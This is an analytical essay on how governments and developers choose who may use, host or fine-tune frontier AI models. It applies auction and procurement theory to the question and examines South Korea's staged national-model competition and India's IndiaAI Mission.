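# How governments and developers select and license parties to operate or fine-tune frontier AI models

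## The rights being granted, the three methods and their information problems

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level available at the time. Few organizations can train one, but many more want to run one, run it with fewer restrictions, or train it further for their own work. They usually need permission, either from the company that built the model (the developer) or from a government, which may be buying the model for its own agencies, paying for its development, or using legal powers over who may have it. The selector is whichever body decides.

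Selectors have three main methods: holding an open competition, negotiating with parties they choose, and licensing anyone who meets stated conditions. States face much the same choice when they allocate radio spectrum, and so do companies when they hire a builder. Most of the theory comes from economists writing about spectrum, takeovers and construction. It applies only in part to AI models, because a licensee who holds a model's weights can copy them and post them online, which a phone company cannot do with spectrum.

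### From an account to a copy of the weights

The rights a selector can grant range from a login to the whole model. Those in between differ mainly in how much the selector can see and take back afterwards.

The idea of grading access to models goes back to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). The debate at that time was about which parts of a model a developer should publish and which it should withhold. The most important part is the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Shevlane argued that publication was the wrong frame because a model is also a tool, and a developer can let people use a tool without giving them the means to build another. He compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. His early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI let approved users access over the internet without giving them a copy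 of the model.

He argues against relying on partial publication because a recipient has either too little technical know-how to use the model at all or enough to use it for anything. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they released it without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users couldn't use the model unless they found substitute code online, which would let them use it without restriction.

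Shevlane also separated two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use a model, for what purposes, and which capabilities are available. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. The second kind matters because anyone who can retrain a model can train the restrictions out of it. His distinction suggests a ranking of rights with five levels, though he did not set one out himself.

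The most limited right is to use the model through the developer's servers. The customer sends requests and receives answers, while the weights stay with the developer. The developer can record every request, cap the volume, close the account, or withdraw a capability from all customers at once if it turns out to be dangerous. It cannot see what the customer does with the answers, and it may not know who is sending the requests, particularly when the customer has built a product on the model that thousands of other people use.

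The next right is use with relaxed safeguards. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse certain requests. The selector keeps the same records and can still cut off access, but it now has to detect misuse that it could previously block. This is hard because a security firm testing its client's network types much the same things as an attacker trying to break into a stranger's. If the selector does find misuse, closing the account prevents further requests but doesn't undo earlier ones.

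The third rung is fine-tuning on the developer's servers. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data to change its behavior. The customer supplies the data, and the developer trains and runs a private variant on its own machines. Shevlane had something like this in mind when he wrote of users making authorized changes at arm's length. The developer can inspect the data, test the variant and delete it. But reading the data may not reveal what the model will learn from it, and testers find only the behavior they think to look for. If the data are confidential and the contract forbids the developer to read them, the developer has even less information.

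On the fourth rung, the partner hosts the weights under contract, so a copy moves to its machines. The developer now relies on the partner's reports and on audits to see how the model is used. To revoke the right, it must demand that the partner delete the files, and it cannot easily confirm that every copy is gone. This is the largest jump on the ladder, for two reasons that Shevlane gives about shared information generally: the giver cannot take it back, and the recipient can pass it on. He considered protections built into the copy, such as scrambling the model or making it resistant to fine-tuning, but judged control from the developer's own servers much better.

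Freely published weights are at the top. Anyone can download them, and the developer sees at most a download count. The developer can attach a license that forbids some uses, sue violators it manages to identify, and decline to publish its next model, but it cannot switch off copies that people have already downloaded.

The methods are ordered by degree of control, which is little guide to danger. A very capable model with relaxed safeguards could do more harm, even behind a closely monitored login, than a weak model whose weights are published. It also matters who chooses the users. Shevlane noted that developers could hand access decisions to other bodies or that governments could regulate them. A government that chooses the users of a company's model usually sees only the information the company passes on, and it depends on the company to cut off access.

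### Three ways to choose

In an open competition, such as South Korea's contest for national AI models, any eligible party may apply and the selector ranks applicants against published criteria. In a negotiated selection, the selector approaches chosen parties and settles terms with each, as Anthropic did when it offered a model by invitation under the name Project Glasswing. A license, granted by contract or by law, permits a party that meets stated conditions to use, host or alter a model.

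An applicant can fail in a different way under each method. In a competition, a qualified applicant can lose because places are limited and others were better. Under licensing, an applicant is refused only if it doesn't meet the conditions, however many others do. In a negotiated selection, a potential applicant may never learn that the opportunity existed.

In the textbook chapter *Auctions*, Rasmusen (2006) calls bargaining "slow but flexible" and auctions "fast but rigid". An auction is a competition that ranks bidders by price, and most of the theory is about auctions because prices are easy to put into equations. Licensing is also rigid because its conditions have to anticipate every kind of applicant, but once they are written, a clerk can process the ten-thousandth applicant as quickly as the first. Real schemes mix the methods. For example, a government may run a competition to pick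 three firms and then spend months negotiating with each.

### What the selector cannot see

All three methods run into the same three problems, though to different degrees.

In adverse selection, the selector cannot fully see an applicant's competence or intentions before choosing. An insurer that offers everyone health cover at one price will attract people who know they are ill. Similarly, an offer of less restricted access to a model will appeal to both security professionals and the attackers they defend against, and both can submit the same application. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005), in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, credit the economist George Akerlof with showing in 1970 that markets can fail when one party's payoff depends on what another party knows.

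Moral hazard is the problem that the selector cannot fully see what a party does once it has been chosen. The standard example is the driver who stops locking the car after insuring it against theft. Rasmusen's *Mechanism Design and Post-Contractual Hidden Knowledge* (2005) describes a less obvious version, in which both sides are equally ignorant when they sign the contract and one later learns something the other does not. For example, a partner might fine-tune a model for chemistry homework and find a month later that the variant is good at things nobody had discussed.

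Hold-up is one side's power to demand new terms after the other has come to depend on it. For example, a landlord who knows that a restaurant owner has spent heavily on a kitchen might double the rent at the next renewal. A ministry that has rebuilt its casework around one company's model faces the same risk, as does a developer that has built a special version of its model, or a special data center, for one government customer.

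Fear of hold-up can undermine the selection itself. *Sequential Procurement with Limited Commitment* (Fugger, Gretschko and Pollrich, 2019) studies a buyer who uses an auction to choose a long-term supplier but cannot commit to keeping the agreed terms. A low bid reveals that a supplier's costs are low, which the buyer can use against it when renegotiating. Suppliers may therefore all bid high to hide their costs. In both the paper's theory and its experiments, auctions that pay the winner its own bid had poor results for efficiency and for the buyer.

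Moving along the ladder of rights eases one of these problems and worsens another. A developer that can cut off a customer at any moment is well placed to limit moral hazard, but that power also gives it leverage when the contract comes up for renewal. Customers that hold their own copy of the weights are much less exposed to such pressure, though the developer has correspondingly less control over what they do.

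### The case for one more bidder

The best-known argument for open competition comes from *Auctions Versus Negotiations* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1996). It proves that a plain auction earns more for the owner of a company than the best possible negotiation with one fewer bidder, under assumptions that matter a good deal for AI models.

In their starting example, an owner is selling something that is worth nothing to her. There is one possible buyer, whose value for it is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. She knows this range but not the buyer's actual value. The best way for her to negotiate is to make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer at a price p. The buyer accepts with probability 1 − p, so she earns p(1 − p) on average, which is largest at p = 1/2. At that price, she sells half the time and earns 1/4 on average.

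A second owner has two such buyers but no bargaining power. She must run an English auction, in which the price rises until one bidder is left, and accept the result however low. The price stops when the bidder with the lower valuation drops out, so she earns the lower of two independent draws between 0 and 1, which averages 1/3. The extra bidder is worth more to her than the right to set a price.

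When the first buyer's value is above 1/2, the fixed price earns 1/2, slightly more than the auction's average of 11/24. The auction makes up for this when the first buyer's value is below 1/2, because it still earns 5/24 on average while the fixed price earns nothing.

To turn the example into a theorem, Bulow and Klemperer use marginal revenue from monopoly theory, with the probability of a sale, q, as the quantity. A price of 1 − q sells with probability q, so revenue is q(1 − q) and marginal revenue is 1 − 2q. A buyer with value v corresponds to q = 1 − v, which gives a marginal revenue of 2v − 1. An owner's expected revenue equals the expected marginal revenue of whoever ends up with the item. With one buyer and the best fixed price, this is the average of 2v − 1 when it is positive and zero otherwise, or 1/4. With two bidders, the item goes to the one with the higher value, which averages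 2/3, so expected revenue is 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3.

The general proof uses the fact that the extra bidder's marginal revenue averages zero in this example and at least zero in general. (At a price of zero everyone buys and the owner earns nothing, so the average over all buyers must be zero.) The negotiator gets the larger of the first buyer's marginal revenue and a certain zero, while the auctioneer gets the larger of that same marginal revenue and an uncertain amount that averages zero. Anyone who can keep the larger of two amounts prefers the uncertain one to a certain zero. The same reasoning works when comparing N bidders with N + 1.

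The theorem assumes that bidders are statistically alike and that marginal revenue rises with a bidder's value. Its comparison with every possible negotiation also assumes that bidders are risk-neutral and that their private information is independent. When their information is related, the auction still beats the standard selling methods, but in theory an owner could design a scheme that extracts everything from N bidders and beats the auction.

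The last assumption is that every bidder is "serious", meaning the item is worth at least as much to the bidder as to the owner. If the second bidder is serious only with some probability, the auction's revenue falls in proportion. In the uniform example, that probability must be at least 3/4 for the auction to raise as much as the fixed price. Otherwise the owner would do better to negotiate with the one buyer she knows is serious.

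Bulow and Klemperer therefore advise owners to put their effort into finding more bidders and to refuse a buyer who offers good terms in return for keeping others out. In 1993, for example, the film company Paramount agreed to sell itself to Viacom although it knew that a rival, QVC, wanted to bid. The deal gave Viacom options on 24 million Paramount shares and a $100 million fee if anyone else bought the company. QVC sued and the Delaware courts sided with it, which was the right decision by Bulow and Klemperer's analysis. They note that competition also helps buyers, since bidding among suppliers leads to a lower average price than negotiating with fewer of them.

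So a selector who wants to negotiate with one favored partner needs a reason. One possible reason is that no extra bidder exists. If only three companies in the world can supply a model of the required quality, and the selector is already talking to all three, the theorem is not useful.

Another problem is that taking part is expensive. Bulow and Klemperer (2009), in *Why Do Sellers (Usually) Prefer Auctions?*, compare an auction with a process in which possible buyers decide one at a time whether to enter. The one-at-a-time process is always more efficient, because fewer parties spend money on a hopeless bid. The auction still usually earns the seller more, because it attracts more bidders. A government that also cares about the bidders' money therefore has a reason not to use an auction. *Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design* (2024) studies contests in which every entrant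 bears costs whether it wins or not. It shows that a buyer may do best to favor some bidders from the start when avoiding duplicated costs matters more than picking the most efficient winner. A contest in which each team must train a model before the judges rank it fits this setting well, since the losing teams also bear the cost of training.

### Hidden quality

In Bulow and Klemperer's model, the seller auctions a known object for money. But a government choosing a developer is buying something whose quality it may not learn for years, so a low bid may be a sign of poor quality.

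Manelli and Vincent (1992), in *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, showed that when suppliers know the quality of their goods and the buyer does not, an award to the lowest bidder typically buys the lowest quality. Good work usually costs more to do, so the supplier that can bid lowest is likely to have the worst product. The published version, Manelli and Vincent (1995), has the same title and concludes that the common auction is frequently inefficient in procurement.

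Suppose one supplier can do a good job at a cost of 6, worth 12 to the buyer, and another can do a bad job at a cost of 2, worth 3. The buyer cannot tell which is which. If it runs an auction in which the price falls until one supplier remains, the good one drops out at 6 and the buyer pays the bad one 6 for something worth 3, a loss of 3. If instead it picks a supplier at random and offers 6, either will accept, and the buyer gets something worth 7.5 on average, a gain of 1.5. The random offer resembles a procedure that one of the 1992 results found to be best in some plausible settings, in which the buyer puts the suppliers in an order and makes each a take-it-or-leave-it offer in turn. That procedure looks a lot like negotiation with chosen parties, and the argument for it does not depend on the buyer being a good negotiator.

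Later work tries to keep the auction but limit price competition. Lopomo, Persico and Villa (2023) study an auction with a floor below which nobody may bid. A very low floor changes nothing, while a high enough one ends price competition, so the buyer in effect draws lots. They find that, under mild conditions, some auction of this type is the best a buyer can do, and they point to floors in certain Medicare auctions and Japanese public tenders. In *Optimal Procurement Design*, Zhang (2025) reaches a related result, in which the auction restricts bids to particular ranges. One of Zhang's examples is custom software, whose stability a buyer often discovers long after signing.

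All of this assumes that the buyer cannot measure quality at the time of the award. When it can, competition looks good again. Asker and Cantillon (2010) found that auctions that score price and quality together capture a significant share of what the ideal procedure would add for the buyer over an efficient auction. Bargaining does less well, and often falls short of even the efficient auction. A selector can test a model's or a team's coding ability before it decides, but it cannot run a similar test for whether a company will guard the weights carefully in two years' time. Competition seems well suited to the first kind of quality but badly suited to the second, and a frontier model award usually involves both.

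When the selector is selling access, high bids are more suspicious than low ones. A criminal group that expects to extort millions could outbid a hospital's security staff for an unrestricted model.

### Contracts that nobody can write in advance

An auction needs a finished specification, because bids are comparable only if everyone is bidding on the same thing. In *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2009) studied what buyers do when the specification is poor, using a comprehensive data set of private-sector building contracts awarded in Northern California between 1995 and 2000. Private owners are informative because they can choose freely, whereas international trade rules require governments to put most large contracts out to open tender. Almost half of the private non-residential projects were negotiated. The analysis suggests that auctions may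 perform poorly when projects are complex, when the contract is incomplete and when few bidders are available.

The reason is clear in construction. A contractor who spots a mistake in the drawings while bidding has a strong incentive to keep quiet, win with a low price, and charge for the change once the foundations are in. In a negotiation, the contractor can raise the mistake before work begins and take credit for finding it. The later charge is another case of hold-up, and the auction removes the discussion in which the parties might have prevented it.

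Frontier models fit all three conditions rather well. Contracts for them have to cover behavior no one has observed, uses no one has thought of, and successor models that do not yet exist. Still, the Californian evidence shows which method owners chose, but not directly how the same buildings would have turned out under the other method. The owners may also have negotiated because they liked a particular builder.

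There is also a theoretical objection that gaps in a contract need not in themselves leave the buyer worse off. Gretschko and Pollrich (2019), in *Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Procurement*, model a long project in which changing circumstances alter the suppliers' costs and no contract can list every circumstance. In their model the buyer does exactly as well as with a complete contract, because the allocation that the best complete contract would prescribe remains the best choice at each later step. But the model deals with changing costs, and the harder gap in an agreement over an AI model is likely to be about permitted uses, where the two sides may disagree about what they wanted in the first place.

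### Harm to people outside the deal

Bids measure what an item is worth to the bidder but not how the sale affects everyone else, and with dangerous goods those effects can matter most. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) builds a model around the arsenal that Ukraine inherited from the Soviet Union, which included 176 intercontinental missiles. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but badly wanted nobody else to have them.

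In the model, each possible buyer has a value for the item and suffers a loss that depends on which other buyer gets it. Suppose two buyers each value the item at 1 and would each lose 5 if the other had it. If the owner sells to one of them, she can charge at most 6, which is the item's value of 1 plus the loss of 5 that the buyer avoids by keeping it from the rival. If she keeps the item, she can charge each of them 5 for not selling to the other, and earns 10. When the harms are much larger than the values, the owner earns the most by keeping the item and charging both buyers. Ukraine, for example, dismantled its nuclear weapons and received hundreds of millions of dollars in American aid, and Russia is thought to have canceled about $900 million of Ukraine's debts.

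Jehiel and Moldovanu show in their later survey that such harms complicate ordinary auctions even when bidders have complete information, because a bidder's willingness to pay depends on who it thinks will win if it doesn't. In one of their examples, three firms place the same value on an innovation but fear each other to different degrees. With a value of 10 and suitable harms, the two firms that fear each other most may compete until one wins at a price of 16, or the third firm may win at 12, and the auction rules don't determine which happens. Firms may also gain by staying out of the auction, in the hope that another firm facing the same harm will pay to keep the newcomer out. A bank or a security company deciding what early access to a frontier model is worth would face the same problem, since much of the value depends on whether its rivals have it too.

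These models fit AI imperfectly because the injured parties in them are other buyers, who have money and take part in the sale, so the owner can charge them for protection. The patients of a hospital that an attacker shuts down with the help of an AI model have no money to offer and no part in the sale. Suppose one applicant would pay 5 for access and harm no one, while another would pay 8 and do 20 worth of damage to strangers. An auction gives access to the second applicant. The strangers can't bid against it, so somebody has to act for them. Jehiel and Moldovanu mention that governments awarding mobile phone licenses in Europe cared about consumers, and so about how many licenses to award and to whom. Some used auctions and others used "beauty contests", in which officials judge written plans.

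The survey also finds that if winners can resell and the parties are patient, who gets the item first makes no difference to welfare in the long run, and the final outcome may still be a bad one. A good first allocation combined with limits on resale may therefore be preferable. Such limits are practical for a model on the developer's servers, because the developer can watch for shared accounts. If the weights are on another party's machines, the limits depend on that party's honesty and security.

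### How strict a check should be

If the selector cannot use price to sort applicants, it has to screen them itself. The usual tool is a know-your-customer check, which verifies who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. Every such check rejects some honest applicants and admits some malicious ones. Making it stricter keeps out more malicious applicants but also rejects more honest ones.

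Suppose 10,000 parties apply for access and 100 of them are malicious. A light check passes 98% of the honest applicants and 10% of the malicious ones. A strict check passes 70% of the honest applicants and 1% of the malicious ones.

| Check | Honest applicants admitted | Malicious applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,900 | 100 |
| Light | 9,702 | 10 |
| Strict | 6,930 | 1 |

Compared with no check, the light check stops 90 malicious applicants and turns away 198 honest ones, so it is worth using if one malicious user does more harm than 2.2 honest users do good. Moving from the light check to the strict one stops 9 more malicious applicants and turns away 2,772 more honest ones, so the strict check is worth using only if one malicious user does more harm than about 308 honest users do good. It would be hard to argue against the light check for any model capable of serious damage.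 Whether to use the strict check depends on numbers that selectors mostly have to guess.

The figure of 308 depends heavily on how common malicious applicants are. It would rise to about 3,100 if 10 of the 10,000 applicants were malicious, and fall to 28 if 1,000 were. Selectors rarely know this proportion, and any records they have omit the attackers who got through undetected. The pass rates are guesses too, and they will drift as malicious applicants learn what the check looks for. The honest applicants who fail are also unlikely to be a random sample, because a strict check tends to ask for paperwork, and a two-person security firm or a foreign university has less of it than a bank does.

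Screening doesn't prevent accounts from being misused after admission. If one honest account in a thousand later falls into hostile hands through theft or carelessness, then under the strict check that adds about 7 hostile users to the 1 who slipped through. Most of the remaining danger would then come from the accounts of customers who deserved to pass, and better monitoring would help reduce it.

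The comparison also assumes that harm adds up user by user. That is reasonable when the developer can monitor each account and close it, but not when applicants receive the weights themselves, because a single holder can leak them to everyone. The relevant risk is then the chance that at least one malicious applicant is approved. If 100 malicious applicants each have an independent 1% chance of passing the check, that risk is about 63%. The strict check that seemed excessive for account access is therefore too weak for releasing weights, and a selector that wants to share weights while keeping them from spreading has to start with a far shorter list of applicants.

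## Open competition: South Korea's and India's national model programs

South Korea and India have both run open competitions for government support to build a national AI model. These competitions select who builds or adapts a model, rather than who may use an existing one. The winners mostly get time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI. The Korean teams promised to let other companies use their models commercially, so there is little point in screening the teams for the risk of leaking the weights. The governments needed to find out which teams could build or adapt a model.

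India judged proposals and then allocated chips. South Korea also started with proposals, but it planned to test the teams' models every six months and eliminate one team each time.

### Why drop teams in stages

Staged elimination is a way to avoid adverse selection, because a ministry can pay for a few months of work and look at the result before committing the rest of the money.

Suppose two teams look the same on paper and each has an even chance of being strong. A finished model costs 100 to build and is worth 180 if the team is strong and 60 if it is weak. A ministry that picks one team at the start pays 100 for a model worth 120 on average, a gain of 20. If the first 20 of that 100 pays for a trial model that shows whether the team is strong, the ministry can instead fund both trials for 40, then spend the remaining 80 to finish a strong team's model if it finds one. It finds one three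 times in four and then gains 180 − 80 = 100 before subtracting the cost of the trials, so its average gain is 75 − 40 = 35.

A third trial raises the chance of finding a strong team to 7/8, but it also raises the total cost of the trials to 60, so the average gain falls to 27.5. Staging therefore helps, but a program can carry too many teams.

The prospect of a trial may also improve the pool of applicants, because a team that knows it can't deliver most of what it proposes has less to gain from applying. But the example assumes that the trial's results are correct, and much of the argument in South Korea has been about whether they are.

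### The Korean call and the first five teams

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT opened a call in June 2025 for Korean foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt. The ministry wanted to reduce the country's reliance on foreign suppliers. According to The Asia Business Daily, applicants had to explain how they would contribute to the country, for example by widening public access to AI. The government's share of the funding depended on each company's size and on how openly it would publish its model.

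Fifteen groups applied. The ministry invited ten to give presentations and then chose five, as Inven Global reported in *Naver Cloud, UpStage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research*. The leaders of the five consortia were Naver Cloud, from the country's main search company; SK Telecom, a mobile operator; LG AI Research; NC AI, from a video game group; and Upstage, a startup. The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* lists Kakao, KT and Motif Technologies, a small company, among the groups that were not chosen.

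The ministry wanted models with about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The Korea Times (2025) put the government's support at around 200 billion won ($136 million). Most of it went on computing power, and the allowance grew with each round. *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation* (Kim, 2026) lists about 500 Nvidia B200 GPUs in the second half of 2025, 768 in the first half of 2026 and around 1,000 in the second half, when each surviving team's share cost 40 billion won. ("Dokpamo" is the Korean abbreviation for the project.) The teams also received training data. The only breakdown is in *South Korea Selects Five Consortia for Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project*, from the aggregator Particle.news, which lists 10 billion won of shared datasets and 2.8 billion won of specialized data for each team.

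### Round one and the meaning of "from scratch"

The five teams presented their first models at the end of December 2025, and the ministry announced the result on January 15. It scored them out of 100, with 40 points from benchmarks (standard tests that a computer can mark), 35 from a panel of experts and 25 from users. Digital Today reported that the ministry had worked out the method in talks with the teams. The day before the result, ZDNet Korea's *정부, 독파모 1차 평가에 개별 벤치마크 추가…"모델별 성능 본다"* (2026) reported a late addition to the method, which let each team add two benchmarks of its own choice to the 13 they all shared.

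LG AI Research came first in all three parts of the evaluation, with 33.6, 31.6 and a full 25 points. The ministry eliminated NC AI for falling short of a benchmark threshold. It had planned to drop only one team, so Naver Cloud's top-four finish should have kept it in the competition. But the ministry eliminated Naver too, because it judged that the model was not truly Naver's own.

The requirement was apparent from the start, when the ministry chose the five teams in August 2025 and praised them because they ["seek to build foundation models from scratch"](The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025)).

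Read strictly, that phrase means that a team itself trains every weight in the model. It can also mean, more loosely, that the team designs and trains the main language model but may use open-source parts elsewhere, much as ordinary software companies do.

By early January, the dispute over who had built what had become public. Korea JoongAng Daily's *LG AI Research discloses details of K-Exaone* (2026) listed three complaints: that Naver had used open-source technology from the Chinese company Alibaba, that Upstage's model resembled one from Zhipu AI, and that SK Telecom's configuration looked similar to DeepSeek's. The configuration complaint is the weakest, because a configuration is a design, and a team can copy a published design and still train all its own weights. A complaint about reused weights would be stronger, because they carry the results of someone else's training and an examiner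 can compare two sets of weights number by number.

The case against Naver rested on the ministry's finding that the company had fine-tuned and used some existing weights, as reported in Digital Today's *Government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project*. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) describes reporters at the briefing pressing Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung about Naver's encoder, the component that turns an input such as an image into a form the rest of the model can process. According to ZDNet Korea's *LG AI연구원·SK텔레콤·업스테이지, 'K-AI' 1차 평가 통과* (2026), the ministry now defined an independent model as one whose makers carry out the whole process themselves, from designing the architecture and building the data to training from freshly initialized weights. Upstage and SK Telecom advanced.

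The ministry's rule seems sensible for a project about independence, and an examiner can check it, but the ministry could have stated it in the call. ZDNet Korea's *정부, 'K-AI' 2차 평가 재정비…"프롬 스크래치·오픈소스 기준 손본다"* (2026) reported that Ryu conceded on the day that the ministry had not fixed every criterion at the start, and that he promised more precise rules on training from scratch and on open-source parts. If Naver had known about the strict reading in August, it could have trained its own encoder, though the encoder might have been somewhat worse. Instead, the ministry lost a team it had placed in the top four, without learning whether that team could have met the rule.

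A late definition also resembles hold-up, because the selector sets the terms after the entrants have spent their money. A selector that has already seen the entries can also write the definition to fit the one it prefers. Nothing suggests that the ministry did this, but the losing entrants cannot rule it out.

The ministry then announced an extra call for one team, open to newcomers and the teams it had dropped. Naver, NC AI and Kakao all declined. *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026) cites an industry insider who said many companies saw little return for the risk. Losing in public may hurt a large company more than a startup, so repeated elimination can deter strong applicants as well as those that exaggerate their abilities.

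Motif applied and won the place. In 2025 it had passed the document review but failed at the presentation, according to ZDNet Korea's *모티프테크놀로지스, 독파모 추가 공모 참여…경량화 전략 전면에* (2026).

### Round two: the best benchmark score goes out

For the second round, in August 2026, the ministry kept the split of 40, 35 and 25 points but changed what went into each part. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international composite of hard tests in areas such as coding and science, now accounted for 25 of the benchmark points, and tests by a Korean state agency accounted for the other 15. Ten outside experts judged each team's strategy, results and likely effect on Korean industry. Forty-nine professional users and 185 members of the public tried the models and rated them from 1 to 5. The ministry told Kim that it had consulted the teams several times and that none objected to the final plan.

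On August 18 the ministry eliminated Motif, although its model had scored 47 on the international index, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research.

At first it published only averages and gaps. It withheld the leaders' names because publicity after round one had boosted the top team more than its scores warranted and risked stigmatizing the others, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026). Two days later it relented and named the leader in each category. On August 27, after Motif had filed an objection and the other teams had agreed, it released all four teams' scores. The table uses the breakdown in Segye Ilbo's *벤치마크 1위 모티프, '독파모' 탈락… "평가 기준 공개하라"*, with user scores calculated by subtracting the other scores from the totals.

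| Team | International index (25) | State agency tests (15) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

The official weights are a poor guide to what decided the result. Expert scores counted for 35 points but differed by only 2.4 between the best and worst teams, while user scores counted for 25 and differed by 5. Without the user scores, LG AI Research would have come last with 50.1 points, and Motif would have been second with 51.7, 0.1 points behind Upstage. Ryu told reporters that it was hard to call any single item decisive, according to Money Today's *'National Representative AI' Selection Competition 'Dokpamo', Major Overhaul Next Year?* (2026), but the scores the ministry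 later released don't really support him. He was right, though, that the general public's 10 points made no difference to who was eliminated.

Motif also objected to the way the ministry converted the index into points. In a statement covered by The Korea Times' *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026), it complained that its 16-point lead over LG AI Research had shrunk to about 4. The conversion turned a 100-point scale into a 25-point one, so each team got about a quarter of its index score. But even the best model in the world scored only 63 that month, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026), so a Korean team that matched it would have received fewer than 16 of the 25 points.

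Public buyers often give full marks to the best bid and scale the others in proportion. If the ministry had done that with the index, SK Telecom would have finished on 80.4, Upstage on 80.2, Motif on 78.9 and LG AI Research on 77.7, and LG would have been eliminated. If it had given full marks for matching the world's best model, Motif would still have come last, but by less than one point. All three formulas are defensible. Motif was one of the teams consulted, so its complaint came late, but the teams probably didn't see how much the choice of formula could affect the result.

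The 49 professional users gave Motif 8.4 points out of 15 and SK Telecom 11.6. If the ministry simply multiplied the average rating by three, the gap is about one step on the five-step scale, which is probably too large to be due to chance. Bias is harder to rule out. Motif asked whether the users had known whose model they were trying, since people may rate a famous brand more highly. Motif sent six pages with its objection and says the agency running the project replied only that it had dismissed the case, as Edaily reported in *[단독] 6장 입장문 냈는데…독파모 이의제기에 돌아온 정부 답변은 '기각' 한줄* (2026).

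### Whether the benchmark measured ability

Rival companies had a different suspicion, that Motif had trained for the test. In July the American data company AfterQuery had offered to raise the Korean teams' scores on particular benchmarks, a practice the industry calls "benchmaxxing". The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, and the firm found no evidence of memorization or of training too narrowly for the test. But an industry source pointed out in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"* (Seo, 2026) that Artificial Analysis receives only a model's answers, and answers alone don't reveal what data a company trained on.

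A week later it emerged that AfterQuery was describing itself on LinkedIn as the "sole data partner" for Motif's model. Two of the benchmarks AfterQuery boasted about were current components of the index. In Seo's *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변…"에이전트 성능 위한 협업"* (2026), Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, replied that AfterQuery sells data on many kinds of agent task (work that a model completes using tools) and that a useful model needs such data. He said the scores rose because the model had become more capable.

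Both accounts fit the evidence. Narrow training would explain a high index score with poor user ratings, but so would an awkward interface or an unfamiliar brand. The state agency's tests don't show which is right either, because although Motif came last, only 0.7 points separated the four teams. A better check would be to test the models on new tasks that no company could have trained on, but that are of the same kind as those in the index.

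Most of the academics quoted in Seo's *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (2026) wanted less reliance on any one benchmark. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University suggested using a foreign index only as a pass mark or giving it at most 20–30% of the weight, because relying on it more would mean spending the national budget to climb a foreign leaderboard. He also wanted to replace users' impressions with reproducible measurements of usability, such as response times and running costs. This seems to me the most useful proposal because it would address both Motif's complaint about brands and the complaint about benchmarks.

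Some of the remaining teams want benchmarks to count for less in round three. They may be right, but they scored lower on the index and would benefit from the change.

### The last three teams and a second program

The ministry plans to choose two finalists from SK Telecom, Upstage and LG AI Research in February 2027. Only 1.6 points separated the three in August, when LG AI Research came third overall after leading every category in January. *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the company released an upgraded model for free in November 2026 and said its average performance on 24 benchmarks, in the company's own tests, had risen by more than 70% since July. If those results are even roughly right, a cut in August based on the index alone would have removed LG AI Research three months before it released a much stronger model.

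All of the teams have fallen further behind the leading models. Motif's score of 47 was about 75% of the leading model's 63, well short of the promised 95%. The ministry has responded with a separate frontier program worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), due to start in March 2027. It includes 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin GPUs, while the GPUs for the three remaining teams cost 120 billion won in the second half of 2026.

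The ministry will choose the lead developer of the new program by competitive tender and take an equity stake, with private investors matching its money, according to The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*. It will then concentrate the chips and data on one effort. When the ministry asked the companies in the existing contest, they said that competing at the frontier would need this kind of pooling, The Korea Times reported in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). Their answer is plausible, because a government can afford fewer parallel teams as the cost of a serious attempt rises, but the companies also stand to receive the money.

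South Korea's two programs may compete with each other. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University told The Korea Times, in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026), that if the frontier model succeeds, users may prefer it. A place in the final would then be worth less than the teams expected when they entered.

### India's choice on paper

India's government selected developers under the IndiaAI Mission, a national program it approved in 2024. In January 2025 it invited companies and universities to propose foundation models, and it eventually received about 500 proposals. Applicants described the model they meant to build and the computing power they would need, and the government chose among these plans. The winners did not have to compete in a later round to stay in the program.

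The first winner, in April 2025, was Sarvam AI, a startup in Bengaluru. The government granted it about 4,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs for six months. The H100 is older and slower than the B200, but Sarvam still started with much more computing power than a Korean team had in its first half-year. Three more startups, Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI, followed within weeks, and others joined later in the year.

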